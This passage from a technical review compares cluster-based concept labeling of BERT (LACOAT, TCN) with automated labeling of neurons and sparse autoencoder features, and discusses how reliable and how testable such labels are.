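Given a new sentence, LACOAT estimates how much each word contributed to the prediction and keeps the top words that together account for half the total contribution. A linear classifier then assigns each of those words' vectors to a cluster. Finally, ChatGPT describes what the cluster has in common with the sentence. The researchers withheld the prediction from ChatGPT because, when shown it, ChatGPT justified it whether it was right or wrong.

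*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* also includes the causal test that the 2023 paper lacks. The researchers subtracted the average vector of the most important cluster from the vector that the classifier uses for its decision. In RoBERTa, this changed 46% of predictions about toxic comments and 44% of those about film reviews, while subtracting a random vector of the same length changed under 0.2%. On a task that requires reasoning about pairs of sentences, subtracting the cluster's average vector changed 8.8% of predictions and subtracting a random one changed 0.55%.

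These are large effects, though the random vector is a weak control. After training on film reviews, 95% of RoBERTa's final-layer clusters each came almost entirely from one class of review, positive or negative, so subtracting any "positive" cluster might flip a positive prediction, whatever else its members have in common. Subtracting a different cluster from the same class would show whether the specific concept matters.

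Annotators found the clusters more useful than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. In an evaluation of 50 predictions, the clusters helped annotators understand 44 of the predictions. ChatGPT's descriptions helped with 17, made no difference for 29 and hindered understanding of 4. They helped with only one of the 22 incorrect predictions.

### Later uses

Few researchers seem to have reused TCN itself. Related work from 2025 and 2026 mostly follows the general approach but builds new clusters, often because it concerns newer models or a specific task.

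*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, from a group at Iowa State University, is the closest parallel by other researchers. It releases its labeled clusters as CodeConceptNet and adapts LACOAT to explain how a model identifies a programming language. In a user study, the most important token alone explained 24.3% of cases, and adding the cluster explained another 37.0%. The paper cites LACOAT and the 2022 clustering study but not the 2023 paper on ChatGPT labels.

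*Beyond Linear Concepts* arrived at a similar procedure through computer vision. Unlike the clustering algorithm used to build TCN, its algorithm can leave a vector unassigned, and it placed a median of only 45% of tokens in any concept.

Other researchers now use the original clustering as a baseline. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a network to predict a higher layer's vectors from a lower layer's, using a limited set of concept vectors. People guessed the model's prediction correctly 78% of the time when shown the resulting concepts and 54% when shown LACOAT's clusters. Removing a concept from RoBERTa's vectors for film reviews cut accuracy by 93% with the new method and 29% with clustering. In Llama 2, clustering did slightly better on the same reviews, cutting accuracy by 14.1% compared with 13.3% for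 the new method.

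## How the method compares with automated labeling of neurons and features

Most research on automated labeling concerns single neurons or features found by sparse autoencoders. Researchers in this area have done more than the QCRI group to check whether labels are correct, and many of their checks could also work for clusters.

### Clusters, neurons and features

In the QCRI method, each sampled occurrence of a word belongs to exactly one cluster per layer, and ChatGPT names each cluster based on a list of its words.

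In this literature, a neuron is usually a unit inside a layer's feed-forward network, not a position in the word vector. It has a numerical activation for every token in a text rather than a set of members like a cluster, so its label has to describe what makes the activation high. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short label fits them.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to turn a model's vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, and then to rebuild x from the list:

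f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeping most of the list at zero, so typically under 1% of the list is active for any one token. Each position in the list is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the feature's direction in the model's vector space.

Several autoencoder features can be active at once. An occurrence of "nurses" could activate one feature for plural nouns and another for medical jobs, whereas clustering has to put it in a single group. This may partly explain why meaning and form compete in the cluster labels. An autoencoder could in principle have separate features for sports scores and hyphens.

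| Unit | What the labeling model sees | What makes a label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | A list of the member words | It doesn't describe the members, or it describes other clusters equally well |
| Neuron | Text excerpts with the neuron's activation for each token | It predicts high activation where the activation is low, or the reverse |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Text excerpts in which the feature is active | The feature is active on text outside the label, or inactive on text that fits it |

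A label can fit every example and still be wrong. EleutherAI, a research group that labels features in bulk, discusses a feature that activates on "stop" only when it follows "don't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but someone who saw only examples that activate the feature would have no reason to reject it. The people who judged ChatGPT's cluster labels were in the same position, because they saw only the members of each cluster.

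### OpenAI's neuron explanations

Two other groups published labeling methods in May 2023, and Mousi and colleagues discuss neither. On May 9, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI released *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

GPT-4 first received excerpts that strongly activated a neuron, along with the activation for each token, and wrote a short explanation. Then GPT-4 received only the explanation and a text, and predicted the neuron's activation for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the two were uncorrelated.

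Over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledges that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human-written ones. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives the average score for neurons in layer 10 as 0.147. When the OpenAI researchers searched that layer for directions that were easier to explain, the average rose to 0.718. Some of that gain was to be expected, because they had adjusted the directions to raise this score. Still, it suggests that much of the problem came from choosing neurons as the thing to explain.

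A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the same explanations and found them far from faithful, even for the top-scoring 0.6% of neurons.

These scores aren't comparable with the 90.7% of cluster labels that people accepted. OpenAI scored an explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict a neuron's activations without seeing them, whereas a cluster label only had to seem right to people who could see the words it was based on.

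### SASC

*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SASC (Summarize and Score), a method for explaining any function that takes in text and returns a number. Examples include a neuron and a model of how one small region of a person's brain responds to a podcast.

SASC runs the three-word phrases in a text collection through the function, takes 30 at random from the 50 with the highest values, and has GPT-3 summarize them in five candidate explanations. GPT-3 then writes 20 new sentences for each candidate, half of them related to it and half unrelated. SASC runs these through the function too and keeps the candidate with the highest score:

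score = mean value on related sentences − mean value on unrelated sentences

The unit is the standard deviation of the function's values on the original text collection.

The main test of SASC used 54 artificial functions, each designed to respond to a known topic such as math. SASC identified the topic 88% of the time, compared with 75% without its scoring step. Scoring also helped when the evidence was worse. When the phrases came from a collection about something else, accuracy was 67% with scoring and 54% without it. When heavy noise was added to the functions' values, it was 68% with scoring and 46% without. Mousi and colleagues used ChatGPT's first answer for each cluster, so generating and testing several labels might have improved their results.

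Singh and colleagues also used SASC to explain 1,500 "transformer factors" in BERT. These are directions found with dictionary learning, a forerunner of the sparse autoencoder. Compared with 31 explanations that people had written in earlier work, SASC's explanations scored higher 61% of the time, averaging 1.6 standard deviations against 1.0 for the human ones.

SASC's 61% win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because SASC chooses its explanation by maximizing the score, and the people who wrote the human explanations weren't trying to do that. With 31 comparisons, the result is also only 19 wins to 12, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 28% of the time. As with the QCRI comparison, the safest reading is that the machine's explanations were about as good as the human ones.

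SASC's scores were highest in BERT's lower layers, where nobody has evaluated the TCN labels. This is mildly encouraging for those labels, although SASC may have scored higher there just because its use of three-word phrases suits lower layers.

### Scoring a cluster label by prediction

The same idea works for clusters. One would hide some of a cluster's words, have ChatGPT label the rest, and give a judge only the label. The judge then sees the hidden words mixed with outsiders, each in its sentence, and decides which ones fit. Membership is a yes-or-no matter, so balanced accuracy can replace correlation:

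balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of members accepted + share of outsiders rejected)

Guessing gives 0.50 on average.

Suppose a cluster contains ice-hockey teams and ChatGPT labels it "Sports teams". If the judge accepts 40 of 50 hidden members and 10 of 50 random outsiders, the balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.80 + 0.80) = 0.80. If the outsiders instead come from the nearest cluster, which contains football clubs, and the judge accepts 30 of those 50, the balanced accuracy falls to ½ × (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.60.

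Of the two tests, only the comparison with the nearest cluster shows when a label is too generic. For example, ChatGPT labeled 10 of 13 noun clusters "Nouns". That label would probably distinguish a cluster from random words reasonably well, but it would do hardly better than guessing against another noun cluster.

A cluster can contain several occurrences of the same word, so the researchers should hide all of them together. A low score against the nearest cluster could mean that ChatGPT missed what distinguishes the two clusters, or that there is no real difference because the algorithm split one group in two to reach the chosen K. A person would have to read both lists to find out.

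A version closer to SASC would test the label on BERT itself. A language model would write new sentences from the label, and researchers would check whether BERT's vectors for the relevant words fall in the cluster. This would take more work, but it wouldn't depend on a judge's opinion of which words fit.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade the evidence for a feature's label similarly. The evidence is weak if it consists only of selected examples that activate the feature, and moderate if the label also predicts activation on unseen examples, both positive and negative. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives, such as text that activates a similar feature. On this scale, the evidence for the labels in TCN is weak.

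### How reliable automated labels have proved

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey automated labeling of neurons, features and other parts of language models. (They mention the QCRI paper among studies that relied on human annotators, although ChatGPT wrote its labels.) They report that language models often write overly broad descriptions, and that the wording depends heavily on the prompt and the model. Both problems apply to clusters too. The TCN labels come from one model and one default prompt, and it is unclear how many would stay the same if either changed.

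The survey also describes a weakness in scoring labels by how well a language model can use them to predict activations. A good score may reflect the model's own skill at spotting patterns. A cluster test with a language model as judge would have the same weakness.

#### Untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), Heap and colleagues tested whether good scores show that a model has learned anything. They compared sparse autoencoders for trained and randomized Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels. According to a summary by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the overall scores were similar for trained and randomized models in several settings. This is probably partly because a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label, and even an untrained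 network can have such features.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to clusters. In an untrained BERT, occurrences of the same word would probably still cluster together, since they start from the same embedding. But the average cluster in the QCRI sample must hold about 40 distinct words, and without training there is little reason for those words to share a meaning. They might share a word piece, and so some spelling. I expect human evaluators to rate ChatGPT's labels for such clusters much lower.

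If ChatGPT's labels mostly failed on an untrained BERT, the 90.7% result would seem more meaningful. Running this test would take little compute.

#### Shortcuts in the test data

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that some tests of feature labels are easy to pass without the label. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model is given a label and a text with some tokens marked, and classifies whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels.

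In 91% of the examples that activated a feature, the strongest activation was exactly in the middle of the excerpt. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to rebuild them from the site's code. When the marks in the negative examples were placed at random, the rule still scored 0.880. OpenAI's neuron data had a similar flaw, because each neuron's first five texts were always the ones that activated it most strongly. Predicting activity on those five texts scored 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions.

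The labels still have some value. On new excerpts without the position cue, a commercial model scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Chen also didn't find that the cue changed which features ranked highest.

A word list doesn't contain the middle-token cue, but a cluster test could have other shortcuts. If the cluster consists of names and the words from outside it are chosen at random, a rule that accepts every capitalized word will score well whatever the label is. Taking the outside words from the nearest cluster would remove much of this advantage, and scoring a few such rules alongside the judge would show how much remains.

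#### Failures that scores miss

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding out why a feature's label fails. They tested it on 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 examples, explanations from three language models, and three automated scores per explanation. Three experts each spent about two hours sorting features into categories, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest.

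By this procedure, 45% to 51% of the features were well explained. Most of the others, 43% to 46% of the total, had no coherent pattern in their examples, so the problem was in the autoencoder and no label could have been right. For smaller groups of features, the explanations missed a spelling pattern or a shared context.

The percentages are rough because each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand, and the classifier's decisions agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers prepared with help from a language model. The classifier's decisions had a macro-F1 score of 0.23 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' own decisions. More worryingly, a baseline that relied only on automated scores classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained.

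These percentages don't apply to BERT's clusters, but the same types of failure can occur there. A cluster can also be incoherent, and the default prompt gave ChatGPT no way to report this. The missed spelling patterns match the QCRI group's finding that ChatGPT favors meaning over form. One of the DECODE experts remarked that spelling patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones, so human evaluators may have the same bias.

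The experts also found pairs of features with an arbitrary boundary between them. One feature responded to words that start with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had a separate feature. Each explanation was faithful on its own, and the problem appeared only when an expert compared the two features. Such pairs were rare, but they are a good reason to compare neighboring clusters as well.

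### Labels that depend on the text collection

A label for a cluster, neuron or feature also risks being specific to the text collection it was based on. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem for BERT neurons in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). The sentences that activate a neuron most can suggest one simple concept in one collection and a different concept in another.

The QCRI group took all its sentences from news, so a cluster of hyphenated items labeled "Tennis Scores" might include page ranges or chemical names from scientific text. Researchers could check this by assigning words from a different text collection to the existing clusters and seeing whether the labels still fit.

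Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, tried to avoid relying on examples by labeling a feature from its direction alone. They added the direction to the internal vectors of a Gemma 3 model while it processed a fixed prompt, and trained the model's later layers to write the feature's label, using up to 48,000 features with existing labels from Neuronpedia. The trained model can label new features without seeing any text that activates them.

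The best version of SAEVerbalizer agreed with Neuronpedia's labels on 52.3%, 80.5% and 56.1% of the features in three test sets. Without the training, the same model matched 1.2% to 2.5% of the labels. In some disagreements, SAEVerbalizer's label seems better. For a feature that responded most strongly to "forever" in many contexts, Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer's was "forever".

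But agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't show that SAEVerbalizer's labels are correct, because Neuronpedia's labels came from examples and SAEVerbalizer may have learned their mistakes. SAEVerbalizer also can't be applied directly to BERT's clusters. A cluster's mean vector could serve as its direction, but BERT doesn't write text, so researchers would have to translate the vector into the space of a model that does. Meng and colleagues did this between Gemma models that split text into the same tokens, but BERT and Gemma split text differently.

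A label based on examples can correctly describe when a feature is active without explaining what the feature does. Liu and Deng (2026) make this objection in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* They instead use a model's weights to identify which output words a feature promotes. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a feature with a clear set of associated words changed the model's score for the top word more than switching off a comparable feature did. A cluster has no such weights, so the nearest equivalent is to subtract its mean vector, as the QCRI group later did with LACOAT.

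### The case for clusters

Clusters have practical advantages over features. Finding clusters doesn't require training a second network, which is a source of error. The DECODE experts blamed the autoencoder for most of the failures they found. Clustering can go wrong too, but its rules can be stated in a few lines, and it has no training run that could produce a different result when repeated.

The other advantage is that a reader can check a TCN cluster's label against every member of the cluster. Someone checking a feature's label usually reads a selection of examples, and the choice of examples affects what the feature seems to mean. The cluster's membership list is complete only for the QCRI sample, though, and it doesn't show which members are typical and which barely belong.

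The cost of labeling matters less than it once did. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama 3.1 rate, labeling 39,000 clusters would cost about $34.

The membership lists also make the prediction test easy to run on TCN, because researchers wouldn't need to run BERT again. They could hide a fifth of each cluster's distinct words, have a language model label the cluster from the rest, and draw the non-member words from the other 599 clusters in the same layer.
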